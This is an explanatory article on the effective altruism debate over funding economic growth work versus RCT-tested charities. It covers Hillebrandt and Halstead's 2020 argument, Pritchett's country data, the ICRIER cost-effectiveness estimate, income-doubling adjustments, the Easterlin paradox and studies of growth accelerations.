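# Economic growth as a cause in effective altruism

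## The 2020 argument and the country data behind it

Effective altruism is a movement of donors, researchers and charity workers who use evidence and reasoning to look for the ways of helping others that do the most good with a given amount of money or time. Its members usually choose a cause before they choose a charity. A cause is a broad problem that many different projects might address, such as global health, the suffering of farmed animals or the risk of human extinction. Economic growth in poor countries is one candidate. Growth here means a lasting rise in income after inflation, which economists usually track through GDP per capita, a country's yearly output divided by its population. According to the *Economic growth* topic page on the EA Forum, the movement's main discussion site, effective altruists became interested in growth because it appears to be a very cost-effective way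 to reduce poverty and because future growth rates matter for almost every long-run problem, from climate change to the risks of AI.

Effective altruists have given most of their anti-poverty money to causes other than economic growth. GiveWell, a charity evaluator whose advice many of them follow, looks for programmes that save or improve lives cheaply and publishes a short list of top charities. At the start of 2020, every charity on that list ran a programme that researchers had studied in randomised controlled trials (RCTs). In an RCT, researchers randomly assign people or places to receive a programme or go without it, then compare the outcomes. Random assignment makes the two groups alike on average, so a later difference between them reflects the programme rather than, say, the ambition of the people who signed up.

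In *Growth and the case against randomista development* (January 2020), Hillebrandt and Halstead, two effective altruists who had themselves supported this kind of giving, argued that it was a mistake. They defined randomista development as an approach that investigates, evaluates and recommends only interventions that an RCT can test. (The economist Angus Deaton coined "randomista" as a jibe, and some of the people it describes have since adopted it.) This definition covers handing out mosquito nets, but also riskier work such as vaccine research or the crop breeding behind the Green Revolution, since a trial can test a vaccine or a seed. Hillebrandt and Halstead criticised the direct funding of tested programmes, to which GiveWell had moved $161 million in 2018, and largely left the riskier work alone. They also found it odd that advocates of RCTs happily campaign for governments to adopt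 a tested programme, although nobody can run an RCT on the campaign.

They made five claims. They called three of them "quite weak", meaning that a reader has to accept little to agree. These are that prominent economists have given plausible arguments that research on, and advocacy for, growth in low- and middle-income countries does more good per dollar than the programmes randomistas fund; that effective altruists have paid these arguments too little attention; and that people concerned with the present generation should prioritise checking them. The two stronger claims are that improving health is not the best way to increase growth, and that about four person-years of research would find donations to promote growth that are "substantially better than GiveWell's top charities" for the welfare of the present generation. The last claim is a forecast, since nobody had yet done the research.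 One commenter wanted to see it on a forecasting site and leaned towards betting against it.

### Pritchett's case for national development

Most of the underlying argument belongs to Lant Pritchett, a development economist who has worked at the World Bank, Harvard and Oxford. Effective altruists had heard of it before 2020. The economist Bryan Caplan, quoted in Marginal Revolution's *Words of wisdom* (2018), thought Pritchett's *Alleviating Global Poverty* (2018) should be required reading for all of them. *Alleviating Global Poverty* makes the case for both migration and growth, putting migration first. Pritchett estimated that a low-skilled worker who moves from a poor country to the United States gains at least $17,000 a year on average, about forty times the income gain from the best programme that helps people where they live. He argued that large spells of growth also produce many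 times the gains of such programmes.

Pritchett (2019) argued in *Randomizing Development* that countries become good places to live through national development, meaning a more productive economy, a government more responsive to its citizens, a more capable administration and more equal treatment of people by one another. He contrasted this with "kinky" development, which counts progress only up to a low threshold, such as an income of $1.90 a day. Hillebrandt and Halstead used a simple calculation to illustrate the problem. The world spends roughly $500 million a day on aid, and about 500 million people are extremely poor. If each of them already has a dollar a day, cash transfers of another dollar each would end extreme poverty by the $1.90 measure but leave them living on two dollars a day.

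Pritchett later wrote in *Economic growth, to a non-development economist friend* that he would give 80 percent of development effort to national development, and 80 percent of that to growth whose gains spread widely. He thinks RCTs improve the results of spending on targeted programmes by 0 to 2 percent, a judgement for which he offers no calculation.

### Income and welfare across countries

GDP leaves out much that matters to people, including leisure, inequality and how long they live. To gauge how much difference this makes, Hillebrandt and Halstead used a 2016 paper by the economists Charles Jones and Peter Klenow, who combined consumption, leisure, inequality and mortality into one measure of welfare, expressed as an equivalent amount of consumption. The adjustment can be large for a single country. French GDP per capita was 67 percent of the American figure in 2005 (the post gave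 60, which a commenter corrected), but French welfare was 92 percent of the American level, because the French work less, live longer and have more equal incomes. Across all the countries, though, the correlation between GDP per capita and the welfare measure was 0.96.

Some of that closeness arises because the welfare measure includes consumption, and richer countries consume more. Hillebrandt and Halstead conceded the same about the Human Development Index, which includes GDP. Welfare varied more between countries than income did (the standard deviations of their logarithms were 1.51 and 1.27), because most poor countries are worse off than their incomes suggest. Shorter lives alone reduced measured welfare by 15 to 50 percent in the developing countries that Jones and Klenow examined. This could support either pursuing growth or improving health directly.

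The life expectancy figures do not settle the same choice either. Across countries today, life expectancy is more than 20 years higher at an income of $32,500 per person than at $1,000. South Korea moved from the lower income to the higher one between 1950 and 2010. But life expectancy at a given income has also risen by about 8 years since 1950, which Hillebrandt and Halstead credited to public health.

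Pritchett ran a broader test on 140 countries. He compared the Social Progress Index, which draws on 53 indicators from sanitation to religious tolerance and deliberately excludes GDP, with his own index of GDP per capita, democracy and government effectiveness. The correlation was 0.967, slightly inflated because he used a regression to choose the weights that best fit the Social Progress Index. His example is Mozambique, which scored about 30 out of 100 on that index. If it did one standard deviation better than the norm for its level of development, it would reach 36. If it improved by one standard deviation on all three parts of development, it would reach 56, higher than Morocco or Indonesia. The growth advocacy that Hillebrandt and Halstead proposed to fund targets only GDP per capita, while the 0.967 correlation also reflects democracy and government effectiveness.

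Self-reported life satisfaction also rises with income across countries, and almost no country with a GDP per capita below $3,000 averages more than 5 on the usual ten-point scale. A commenter on the post raised the Easterlin paradox, the finding that happiness differs between rich and poor countries at one moment but does not clearly rise within a country as it grows richer. The commenter quoted research in which China's income per head quadrupled in two decades with no gain in life satisfaction. A co-author of the post replied that growth does raise subjective wellbeing a lot, and agreed that someone should find out how much it does so in poorer countries. Economists still argue over the paradox. The evidence on change within countries is more relevant to a donor, because a donation to growth work is an attempt to change one country's path.

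### What goes with less poverty

The fit looks even closer for poverty. Pritchett used 389 World Bank household surveys, each recording what people consumed in one country in one year. From each survey he took the median, the consumption of the person in the middle of the distribution, and used it to predict the share of people below three poverty lines: $1.90, $3.20 and $5.50 a day. He fitted a very flexible curve, and the median alone accounted for 98.3 to 98.8 percent of the variation in poverty rates. Hillebrandt and Halstead repeated the figure that anti-poverty programmes account for at most 1.2 percent, which is the variation left unexplained at the line where the curve fitted best. Pritchett calls this an upper bound because it also includes measurement error, price differences and everything else besides the median.

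He then worked out what various improvements would do for a typical country in the poorest quarter of his data and for one in the second-poorest quarter.

| Scenario | Poorest quarter, share below $1.90 a day | Second quarter, share below $5.50 a day |
|---|---|---|
| Average consumption for the group | 72.2% | 74.1% |
| Poverty one standard deviation lower than the median predicts | 68.6% | 70.2% |
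| Growth 2 points a year higher for 20 years | 35.9% | 51.8% |
| Growth 0.2 points a year higher for 20 years | 67.8% | 72.2% |

In the poorest group, an extra fifth of a percentage point of growth does slightly more than a large improvement in how the poor fare at a given median. In the second group, it does about half as much. Neither comparison includes the cost of achieving these changes.

The fit is less impressive than it sounds, for several reasons. The median and the poverty rate are two summaries of the same survey. An income of $1.90 a day comes to $694 a year, and a country whose median person consumes exactly that much has half its people in poverty by definition. Pritchett acknowledges the overlap and replies that programmes could in principle lift the bottom of the distribution without raising the median; the data show that this has rarely happened on a large scale. That is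 a fair answer about the past, but the upper bound is less secure than he suggests. Richer countries also tend to run bigger welfare programmes, and where they do, the regression attributes the programmes' effect on poverty to the median. The same happens with any programme that raises earnings in the middle as well as at the bottom. The median also differs from GDP per capita. Median income in India was less than half of the average, as Alexander Berger of the funder Open Philanthropy pointed out in the comments, so growth can fail to reach the person in the middle.

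Changes over time are better evidence for Pritchett's argument. For each country, he took the longest period between surveys, provided it exceeded ten years, and found that the change in median income predicted 93 percent of the variation in the change in extreme poverty. In China, inequality rose while poverty fell sharply, so the rise in median income accounts for more than all of the fall in poverty.

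The last piece of data is a survey of some 4,000 people in three Indian states, which Hillebrandt and Halstead took from Pritchett's 2018 paper. It asked people who had left poverty how they had done it. Three named help from a non-governmental organisation (NGO), one named illegal activity and one named winning the lottery. Hillebrandt and Halstead conceded that people like to credit their own hard work, and that people who eat iodised salt or improved wheat would not think to mention it. The answers also depend on how many of the 4,000 had ever received help from an NGO. If hardly any had, the survey measures how rare such help is. Very few people would name a programme that reached only one village in a thousand, even if it transformed that village.

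### From differences between countries to the next donation

None of these correlations shows by itself that income is the cause. One commenter suggested that a third factor, such as trust between citizens, might raise both income and welfare, and another suggested that schooling was the real driver in East Asia. Hillebrandt and Halstead appealed to common sense, replying that people with more money buy more food, shelter, schooling and medicine, and are better off for it. This is hard to dispute for private goods, and the evidence is more direct for health. Pritchett points to *Wealthier is Healthier*, a paper he wrote with Lawrence Summers, which found that higher income substantially reduces child deaths. The paper used instrumental variables, a technique that relies on an outside event that changes income and affects the outcome only through income. The technique is only as reliable as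 that assumption about the event, and Pritchett notes that economists have attacked it since, in his view for both good and bad reasons.

Assuming that income causes most of the difference between rich and poor countries, Hillebrandt and Halstead argued that it would be very surprising if deworming were the best way to raise the incomes of the poor. They noted that Danes did not become richer than Ugandans by running more deworming programmes, and that nobody lists deworming among the top thousand causes of the world's economic transformation.

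This is the weakest step in the argument. One commenter compared it to telling a cyclist with a broken leg to buy a better bike because bikes explain the gap between the top twenty riders and the next forty. Another Forum user, ajyl, observed that Denmark never needed deworming, and that the claim stops being persuasive when it is reworded to refer to "health programmes to deal with significant causes of sickness and mortality in Denmark".

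More generally, how much of the difference between countries a factor explains depends on how unevenly it is spread among them and how much it does for each person. This calculation leaves out cost, which a donor also needs to know. The effect that supporters of deworming report, for example, is large for the money but small compared with the gaps between countries. A commenter under the post quoted a passage from *Poor Economics*, by the economists Abhijit Banerjee and Esther Duflo, about Kenyan schoolchildren who were treated for two years instead of one. The extra year cost about $1.36 per child, and as adults they earned 20 percent more, or $3,269 over a lifetime. Pritchett estimates that the same low-skilled Indian worker earns $4,021 a year at home and $23,846 in the United States. A 20 percent gain would barely show up beside a sixfold gap in a comparison of countries, but it would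 still repay its cost more than two thousand times over.

The gain from deworming may not be real. GiveWell treats deworming as a gamble with a significant chance of a small effect. Banerjee and Duflo admitted that the treated children may have gained partly by taking jobs from others, and Hillebrandt replied that no one knows whether there would still be a benefit if every child got the pills. These are good reasons to doubt deworming, but they come from the trials and economic theory, and the country data don't strengthen them.

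Pritchett's own research contains a second example. With Deon Filmer, he found that income, inequality, women's schooling, religion and region accounted for 95 percent of the variation in child mortality between countries, which left almost nothing for health spending to explain. Yet Pritchett says they never doubted that vaccines or rehydration salts could save a life for $100 or $1,000. He attributes this discrepancy to badly run public systems, which turn extra money into very little extra health. That is an argument against giving more money to a dysfunctional ministry, but it applies less to a charity that delivers one cheap product itself.

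Hillebrandt and Halstead did not rest their whole case on correlation. They wrote that the importance of growth does not make growth work more cost-effective, since the chance of influencing policy might be tiny, and they then estimated the payoff from the very large gains of past growth accelerations. The country data can show that growth is worth investigating, but ranking donations also requires costs and probabilities.

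In the comments, an academic economist objected that the post treated malaria nets and vitamin supplements as if their main purpose were to raise incomes, when most of their value comes from preventing death and illness. Another commenter argued that anyone who gives real weight to a right to life should hesitate to trade lives now for consumption later. One of the post's co-authors replied to the first objection that GiveWell rates deworming as its best option for raising incomes and, on its own scale of values, as doing about as much good as the life-saving charities. If growth work beats deworming, it therefore beats nets too. This follows if one accepts GiveWell's exchange rate between lives and income, but the premise that growth work beats deworming rests partly on the same observation that deworming accounts for little of the variation between countries.

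### Does health cause growth, or growth health?

If better health made poor countries grow, the choice would matter much less, because a malaria charity would also be a growth charity. Hillebrandt and Halstead deny this in their fourth claim, relying mainly on a literature review by the economist David Weil. They quote him as judging the evidence that health raises growth to be "relatively weak". In the cross-country comparisons that find large effects, it is hard to separate cause from effect, and the few studies with better methods find small or even negative effects. Research on individual channels, such as healthier children learning more at school, finds positive but fairly small effects. When Weil combined the channels in a simulation, better health produced modest extra growth after a long delay.

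Two commenters who read the review thought the post relied on it too heavily. The post calls it a meta-analysis, but Weil surveyed the literature and added some data analysis of his own rather than pooling many results into a single estimate. One commenter noted that many of the works he covers do support a link from health to income, and that weak evidence about an effect does not show that the effect is weak. The other thought the question was too general, because a donor wants to know what is holding back Senegal today. The average relation between health and growth across all countries, including Norway, may be of little help in answering that.

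Hillebrandt had also cited Weil in an appendix for the claim that growth improves health, and a later commenter found a problem with this citation. Weil credits industrialisation with the great long-run advances in medicine, but he found little evidence that rising national income makes people healthier over shorter periods. Poor countries can draw on a large stock of cheap existing health technology, and he considered political will and competent institutions more important than GDP in determining whether they use it.

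Hillebrandt accepted the distinction between the short and the long run but defended the rest of the argument. He argued that poor countries have more workers than jobs, so employers can replace sick labourers and illness does not hold back output until a later stage of development. Even cheap treatments cost money, and by his rough figures the Democratic Republic of the Congo spends about $10 per person a year on health and rich countries spend $1,000 to $10,000, while perhaps $100 would buy 80 percent of the benefit. He also cited a natural experiment in which an American trade agreement with sub-Saharan Africa cut infant mortality by about 9 percent. Elsewhere in the comments, he made an exception for health measures that protect the developing brain, such as iodised salt, which he said might raise incomes a good deal.

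China's record is hard to reconcile with the view that wealth has to come before health. Another commenter cited World Bank figures in which Chinese life expectancy rose from 44 years in 1960 to 66 in 1979, before market reforms had much effect, while the world average rose from 53 to 63. The starting year fell during a severe famine, which exaggerates the rise, but China still ended the period above the world average while it was very poor. This fits Weil's reading better than Hillebrandt's. It doesn't contradict the fourth claim, since long life did not by itself make China rich. But it weakens the assumption that a donor who pays for growth will also get the health gains, at least within the lifetimes of the people the post set out to help.

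## Estimating the value of a donation to growth work

Comparing a grant for growth work with a grant to a tested charity requires three estimates: the cost of the work, the gain to a country from faster growth, and how much the work raises the chance of that growth. Hillebrandt and Halstead's main example, the Indian Council for Research on International Economic Relations (ICRIER), comes from Pritchett's essay *The Perils of Partial Attribution* (2017). The think tank opened in 1981 to study India's choices in a more integrated world economy, and the Ford Foundation, a large American philanthropy, provided initial funding in 1982. Ten years later India came through an economic crisis, shifted towards markets and foreign trade, and began to grow faster.

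### The think tank and the $3.6 trillion

Pritchett supposed that Ford gave ICRIER $36 million. He admitted that he had "no idea" what the real figure was and picked one that made the division easy. He then supposed that the money raised the chance of ICRIER becoming an effective think tank by 50 percentage points, and that an effective ICRIER raised the chance of India adopting better policies by 10 points. He valued the faster growth at $3.6 trillion, so the expected gain was:

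0.50 × 0.10 × $3.6 trillion = $180 billion

That is $5,000 for every dollar Ford spent. With inputs he called pessimistic, 10 points and 1 point, the gain falls to $3.6 billion, or $100 per dollar. The fiftyfold difference between the two ICRIER estimates comes entirely from guesses about these two inputs. For comparison, he estimated that $36 million spent on girls' schooling at a very optimistic 20 percent return would yield $7.2 million. Studies of schooling usually report returns per year, so that gain should probably recur, but the total would still be smaller than either ICRIER estimate.

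The $3.6 trillion has a firmer basis. In *Trillions Gained and Lost*, Pritchett, Sen and colleagues (2014) searched output data for 125 countries from 1950 to 2010 for breaks, or years when the trend growth rate changed sharply. A lasting upward break is a growth acceleration. For each break, they used the country's earlier growth, its starting income and the experience of other countries to predict how fast it would otherwise have grown. They then added up the yearly differences between actual and predicted output until the next break, discounting them at 5 percent a year. The total is a net present value, which is the value of those future gains in the year the acceleration began.

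India grew by 4.23 percent a year after 1993, compared with a predicted 2.34 percent, and by 6.29 percent a year after 2002, compared with a predicted 2.91 percent. The two accelerations were worth $1.05 trillion and $2.65 trillion, close to the sum in Pritchett's essay. These values depend heavily on the predicted growth rate. Brazil's slowdown after 1980 cost $7.5 trillion by the preferred method, but the estimate falls to $2.1 trillion if Brazil would otherwise have grown at the world average and rises to $10.5 trillion if it would have kept up its earlier pace.

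Pritchett and colleagues also warn that their totals are gross. If a country grows faster because its people save and invest more, the method counts the extra output without subtracting the consumption they gave up, so the totals can't be compared directly with a project's net present value. They measure output in dollars adjusted for purchasing power, which makes Indian output look considerably larger than it would at market exchange rates, whereas Ford paid in ordinary dollars. The method identifies when growth changed but not why, so it can't distinguish a policy reform from a rise in export prices or a change of mood among investors.

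### The 2020 spreadsheet

Hillebrandt and Halstead compared ICRIER with a tested programme, the Graduation approach, which gives very poor households an asset such as livestock, along with training, cash support and help with saving. In trials in six countries, it returned about $1.60 in net present value for each dollar spent. Pritchett reports that, on average and excluding Honduras, $4,545 of spending raised a household's consumption by $344 a year. The trials measured that gain in the third year, and the return depends on assuming that it lasts for decades. At a discount rate of 10 percent instead of 5, the programme's costs exceed its benefits.

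The spreadsheet uses a slightly higher return of $1.70 per dollar. At that rate, spending a billion dollars on the Graduation approach in Ethiopia, which has 100 million people, would add $1.7 billion, or $17 per person. The ICRIER calculation with Pritchett's optimistic inputs gives $4,961 per dollar, which would make growth work 2,918 times as cost-effective as the Graduation approach.

Hillebrandt and Halstead then tried the least favourable assumptions they thought reasonable. They used Pritchett's pessimistic probabilities and replaced India's growth accelerations with Vietnam's from 1989, worth $455 billion. They also replaced the Graduation approach with Malaria Consortium, one of GiveWell's top charities. GiveWell rated Malaria Consortium as 15.8 times as cost-effective as cash transfers, while Founders Pledge, an organisation that advises entrepreneurs on their giving, rated a Graduation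 charity at 5 times. In the spreadsheet, Malaria Consortium therefore returns about three times as much as the Graduation approach, or $5.40 per dollar. Under these assumptions, growth work returns $13 per dollar, only 2.4 times as much as Malaria Consortium, which Hillebrandt and Halstead treat as roughly level.

Even this case is based on a success. The post describes Vietnam's growth episode as the median in Pritchett's sample, but a commenter who went through the full list of about 300 episodes found that the middle one was closer to Ecuador's decline after 1978. Hillebrandt explained that Vietnam was the median of a shorter list of the largest accelerations, and that nobody had checked whether a think tank had anything to do with Vietnam's acceleration. He defended the shorter list by arguing that a funder can choose large, poor countries with bad policies. That is a reason to expect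 better than average results, but a funder in 1981 could not have known which of those countries would grow quickly. A fair estimate would include think tanks in countries that stagnated and those whose advice turned out badly.

### How little economists would need to have achieved

The post also estimates how much influence economists would need to have had to match the Graduation approach. It assumes the world has 40,000 economists who cost $6 billion a year, or $300 billion over fifty years. At a return of 1.6, the Graduation approach would have turned that money into $480 billion. China's acceleration from 1977 was worth $14 trillion, so the profession would match the Graduation approach if its only achievement was to make that acceleration 3.4 percentage points more likely.

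The World Bank spent about $50 million on development economics in 2016. To match the cost-effectiveness of the Graduation approach, that spending would need to have made India's 2002 acceleration about 0.003 percentage points more likely. This counts only one year of spending, though decades of research may have helped bring about the acceleration. Counting twenty years at the same rate would raise the required increase to only 0.064 percentage points.

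At $1.2 billion a year, the International Monetary Fund (IMF) would have cost $60 billion over half a century. Hillebrandt and Halstead gave it a 7 percent chance of averting one $1 trillion crisis. That figure is too low, because applying the 1.6 return they used in their other two calculations gives $96 billion, and so a 9.6 percent chance.

The thresholds are low enough that such errors hardly matter. The harm that economists may have done is harder to dismiss. The twenty largest growth accelerations that Pritchett and colleagues found were worth $30 trillion, while the twenty largest decelerations cost $35 trillion. Hillebrandt and Halstead accept that economists contributed to some of the decelerations, but reply that the record since 1950 is strongly positive overall, and that research which prevented one serious mistake by the IMF would pay for itself many times over.

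These calculations also estimate the average value of all the work economists have done, whereas a donor needs to know the value of funding a little more. If a finance ministry already gets advice from the World Bank, the IMF and five local institutes, a sixth may change nothing, however much the first five achieved. Hillebrandt and Halstead acknowledged that the value of additional funding "remains to be seen".

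### Counting income doublings

In the comments, Alexander Berger of Open Philanthropy objected to measuring the benefits in dollars. An extra dollar does less for a rich person than for a poor one, and people become richer as a growth acceleration continues. The post mentions this in a parenthesis, but Berger thought it was central. He wrote that many people in rich countries have a hundred times the income of people in poor ones, yet their lives are not even ten times better, and they live less than twice as long.

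His example was American zoning. If looser rules on building permanently raised US GDP by 5 percent, the gain would be worth six times India's two accelerations combined, although he considered it far less valuable morally. The 5 percent was only an illustration. One well-known estimate put the gain from looser rules in three US cities at 3.7 percent of GDP. *Housing Constraints and Spatial Misallocation*, a comment on that research in an economics journal, reports errors in the original code and a far smaller effect in a corrected model. Berger's point holds whatever the true figure is, because measuring gains in dollars will always favour rich countries.

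The usual remedy is to assume that welfare rises with the logarithm of income, so that equal percentage gains count equally. A rise in a person's income from *a* to *b* is then log₂(*b*/*a*) doublings. An extra $100 gives 0.19 of a doubling to someone who lives on $700 a year and 0.02 to someone on $7,000. The total benefit is the sum of these yearly figures over all the people affected and all the years the gain lasts. Pritchett uses the same assumption when he argues for philanthropy. He calculates that a dollar is worth 64 times as much to a person at the global poverty line as to one in the richest tenth of Americans.

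India's gain of trillions of dollars looks more modest when measured in doublings of output per person. Its two accelerations left output per person 19 percent and then a further 29 percent above prediction. By 2010 the combined gain was 54 percent, or 0.63 of a doubling. Vietnam's acceleration was worth an eighth as much in dollars, because Vietnam has far fewer people, but it left output per person 105 percent above prediction, slightly more than one doubling. These averages match what people experienced only if incomes at every level grew at about the same rate.

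A rough discount shows how much this could matter. Hillebrandt gave India's GDP per capita as $6,574, nearly ten times the poverty line of $1.90 a day ($694 a year). If each dollar of growth goes to people ten times as rich as those the tested charities help, it counts for about a tenth as much on a logarithmic scale. This discount is probably too harsh, because Indians were poorer during the accelerations. The table applies it to the optimistic and pessimistic cases and adds a medium one, which combines India's accelerations with Pritchett's pessimistic probabilities.

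| Case | Effect on think tank, then on reform | Acceleration | Output per dollar | Growth work compared in dollars | Growth work compared if its dollars count for a tenth |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 10%, 1% | Vietnam | $13 | 2.4 times Malaria Consortium | About a quarter of Malaria Consortium |
| Medium | 10%, 1% | India | $99 | 58 times Graduation | About 6 times Graduation |
| High | 50%, 10% | India | $4,961 | 2,918 times Graduation | About 290 times Graduation |

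If Malaria Consortium is three times as good as the Graduation approach, growth work in the medium case is about twice as good as Malaria Consortium. Growth work is still much better if $36 million can make reform in a country the size of India several percentage points more likely, but worse if the same money adds only a tenth of a percentage point in a smaller country. Nobody has measured that probability, so the models use assumed values. Clare and Goth (2020) reviewed the arguments for Founders Pledge in *Can we drive development at scale?* and concluded that growth does good in the long run. They found little agreement on which specific projects would best promote it and called for more research.

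Berger said that counting only income doublings might undervalue growth, because any improvements it brings in health and schooling should count separately. He doubted that these gains would exceed the direct benefit of higher incomes, but he wanted someone to estimate them.

### The Easterlin paradox

An income doubling counts the same whether one household receives it or a whole country does. The Easterlin paradox casts doubt on this because, as the Happier Lives Institute's *Will faster economic growth make us happier?* puts it, countries that grow faster do not seem to get happier faster. One possible reason is that people compare themselves with their neighbours, so that a rise for everybody leaves each person's standing where it was. If so, a doubling that comes from national growth is worth less than a doubling for one poor family, and the models above are too generous to growth work.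 (The family's neighbours may also feel worse off, which would count against the Graduation approach.)

Researchers still disagree about the Easterlin paradox. *Does Economic Growth Meaningfully Improve Well-being?*, Vadim Albinsky's 2022 re-analysis of Easterlin's research for Founders Pledge, was more optimistic. In a discussion of it, Albinsky argued that the effect in a paper by Richard Easterlin and Kelsey O'Connor is about as large as a Happier Lives Institute meta-analysis would predict. Because the effect is not statistically significant, he thought it gave little reason to change one's mind in either direction. O'Connor rejected the comparison, pointing out that a country which raises its growth rate needs about 71 years to double its income. O'Connor and Easterlin have also found that in ten European countries, the generosity of the welfare state was the best predictor of long-run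 changes in life satisfaction, and growth had no meaningful effect.

Europe is a poor guide to what growth would do in Ethiopia, where more people lack basic goods, but the evidence from poorer countries is not reassuring either. In regressions limited to less developed countries, the link between growth and life satisfaction was weaker than in the whole dataset, and O'Connor wrote that it was unclear why growth does not help more there. Because these estimates are so imprecise, a donor has reason to place a lower value on national growth, though hardly zero, since a child who survives because the family can afford a doctor benefits regardless of what the neighbours earn.

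Founders Pledge has kept income as its measure. *Valuing economic growth*, a later Founders Pledge memo, sets out a simple model for roughly estimating how much higher growth raises individual consumption.

### Halstead's second argument and an economist's reply

Halstead later tried an approach that doesn't use ICRIER. *Economic policy in poor countries*, another Forum post, starts from Open Philanthropy's standard for funding policy work in the United States. Average Americans consume about a hundred times as much as the people who receive cash from the charity GiveDirectly. If welfare rises with the logarithm of income, an American campaign has to raise incomes by $100 per dollar spent to do as much good as giving that dollar to a GiveDirectly recipient. GiveWell's top charities were about ten times as good as GiveDirectly, so matching them requires $1,000 per dollar. Berger had argued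 that much of Open Philanthropy's American policy work probably met the $100 standard and that little of it met the $1,000 one.

Campaigns reach $100 per dollar because they have a small chance of changing a law that affects millions of people. Halstead saw no reason why campaigns in Kenya would lack this leverage, and each extra dollar does far more good there. He concluded that many projects to improve economic policy in poor countries should be 100 times as good as cash transfers, and a handful 1,000 times as good.

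On a logarithmic scale, a 1 percent rise in income is worth the same to a Kenyan as to an American. Halstead's hundredfold advantage therefore arises only if a campaign in Kenya adds as many dollars of income per dollar spent as one in California. Since Kenyans earn much less, that requires a much larger percentage gain, many more beneficiaries or a much cheaper campaign. Any of these is possible, especially where existing policies are very bad, but the argument needs evidence for at least one of them in each country.

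In the comments, a development economist who had advised Founders Pledge on its growth project agreed that effective altruists should do more research on policy, but doubted that the expected returns were higher than those of RCT-based work. Most poor countries have at most about a tenth of the population of the United States. Many have less stable governments, so reforms may not last, and outsiders would first have to build up local knowledge and contacts.

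The economist had also looked into ICRIER. In its twentieth-anniversary report, ICRIER thanked Ford for $250,000, and the earliest annual report the economist could find online, from 2002, showed an endowment of just over $2 million. The economist concluded that $36 million was too high by a couple of orders of magnitude, and pointed out that a smaller gift would make the return larger, but only if Ford could have foreseen it. The anniversary report also doesn't mention the 1991 crisis or the 1993 acceleration. The closest it comes is suggesting that a 1985 book by an economist once affiliated with ICRIER may have influenced policy. The commenter thought a pessimistic estimate of ICRIER's effect should be negative, and a plausible middle estimate was "about 1 in a million" rather than Pritchett's 1 or 10 percent.

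One millionth of $3.6 trillion is $3.6 million, so even if ICRIER owed its existence entirely to a $250,000 grant, the return would be about $14 per dollar. That is eight or nine times the Graduation return in dollars. If each dollar of Indian growth counts for a tenth as much, as in the table above, the two returns are about equal. The one-in-a-million figure is also a guess, but it comes from someone who had read ICRIER's own account of its history.

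The economist added that tested charities can produce equally impressive ratios. GiveWell estimated that its best charities save a life for less than $5,000. When economists assess safety rules, they often value a life saved at around $5 million, and using that value gives a return of 1,000 to one. But the value reflects what people in rich countries will pay to avoid risk, so this calculation has the same flaw that Berger found in the growth figures.

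Halstead had not checked the ICRIER story and said that his case did not depend on it. He argued that China's leaders had sought advice from foreign economists before their reforms, and that even a slim chance of contributing to something on that scale would beat deworming. He pointed out that GiveWell also relies on judgement, and that its staff's adjustments for whether the deworming result would replicate had once differed by a factor of ten. He thought it over 95 percent likely that four person-years of research would find something better than GiveWell's top charities.

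The economist thought the comparison still left out a step. Donors can pay for mosquito nets and be confident that people will receive them, but they cannot buy growth reform in the developing world directly. They can only pay an organisation to argue for it, and the disagreement was about how often such organisations succeed. The economist asked Halstead to put rough numbers on one or two of the organisations Hillebrandt had listed. Halstead replied that he would like to, but that he now worked on the long-term future and did not have time to do it properly.

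## Whether donors can find and fund policies that raise growth

An organisation that persuades a government to change its policies will raise growth only if it recommends the right ones. Economists have tried to identify these policies by studying times when countries began to grow faster.

### What precedes a growth acceleration

*Growth Accelerations* (Hausmann, Pritchett and Rodrik, 2004) searched for sustained increases in growth in 110 countries between 1957 and 1992. It counted an episode if growth per person rose by at least 2 percentage points and then averaged at least 3.5 percent a year for eight years. Output also had to end up above its earlier peak, which rules out recoveries from a slump. The paper found 83 episodes in 60 countries. On average, growth rose by 4.7 points, which left output almost 40 percent higher after eight years than it would otherwise have been. A typical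 country had about a one in four chance of starting an acceleration in any given decade.

Growth accelerations were much harder to predict. In any year, a country had roughly a 6.6 percent chance of being within a year of the start of one. Financial liberalisation raised that chance by about 7 percentage points, and a change of political regime raised it by 5.3. Moves towards autocracy had a larger effect (10.8 points) than moves towards democracy (2.9). These effects are sizeable relative to the 6.6 percent baseline, but they explain few of the accelerations. Even for accelerations that did happen, the model's average predicted probability was only 10 percent.

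Economic reform did worse than either. Hausmann and his co-authors measured it with an index that covers trade barriers, black markets in foreign currency and state control of the economy. In their main results, it had no statistically significant effect. Only 14.5 percent of accelerations came during or soon after a reform, and only 18.2 percent of reforms were followed by an acceleration.

The second figure matters for the ICRIER calculation, which counted all of India's later growth as a benefit of reform. A donor choosing a country in advance can't assume that growth will follow reform. If it follows 18 percent of the time, the expected return falls by more than four-fifths. In the medium case in the table above, growth work would then be roughly as good as the Graduation approach, instead of about six times as good. Even this overstates the return, since some of the countries that grew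 faster after reform would have done so anyway.

The results look better for reform when lasting accelerations are separated from those that faded. Of the 69 episodes with enough later data, 37 were followed by growth of at least 2 percent a year over the next decade. Economic reform and democratisation made these lasting accelerations more likely, whereas financial liberalisation and favourable export prices predicted only the ones that faded. But only 9.1 percent of reforms were followed by a lasting acceleration.

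The data are also shaky. When Hausmann and colleagues checked 56 of their episodes against World Bank figures, 81 percent broadly matched. But Haiti's economy after 1990 grew by 12.7 percent a year in one source and shrank by 5 percent a year in the other. *Good Estimation or Good Luck?* (Xu 2011) repeated the analysis and found the results sensitive to changes in the sample or the measures. *The Anatomy of Start-Stop Growth*, by Jones and Olken, found that take-offs coincide with large, steady increases in trade and that investment plays a negligible part, whereas Hausmann and colleagues had found that investment rose by 16 percent around the start. Both teams agree that poor countries often begin to grow quickly.

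### Whether anyone has a lever for growth

Banerjee and Duflo draw a sceptical conclusion from this kind of record. In *Poor Economics*, they compare the 20 percent rise in earnings among dewormed Kenyan schoolchildren with the fastest sustained growth in Kenya's recent history, about 4.5 percent a year. A policy lever that restored this growth rate would take four years to raise average incomes by as much, and they write that "no one has such a lever". Chris Blattman, another economist who runs trials, has said the case for growth advocacy rests partly on faith, because it is so hard to connect a growth economist's salary to somebody's better life forty years later.

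Hillebrandt and Halstead answered by quoting Pritchett at length. He points out that the governments of China, India, Vietnam and Indonesia changed their policies to grow faster, partly on the evidence of economists, and that their countries then grew much faster. A sceptic, he argues, has to attribute all of this to luck. Venezuela's leaders ignored economists' warnings, and the economy collapsed, as economists had predicted. Pritchett concedes that standard advice seemed to fail in Latin America's "lost decades" and in some former Soviet countries, but replies that many of the most prescribed medicines work for only a third of patients. He also cites a 2018 paper by William Easterly, long a critic of the market reforms known as the Washington Consensus, as a sign that dismissing such advice altogether goes too far.

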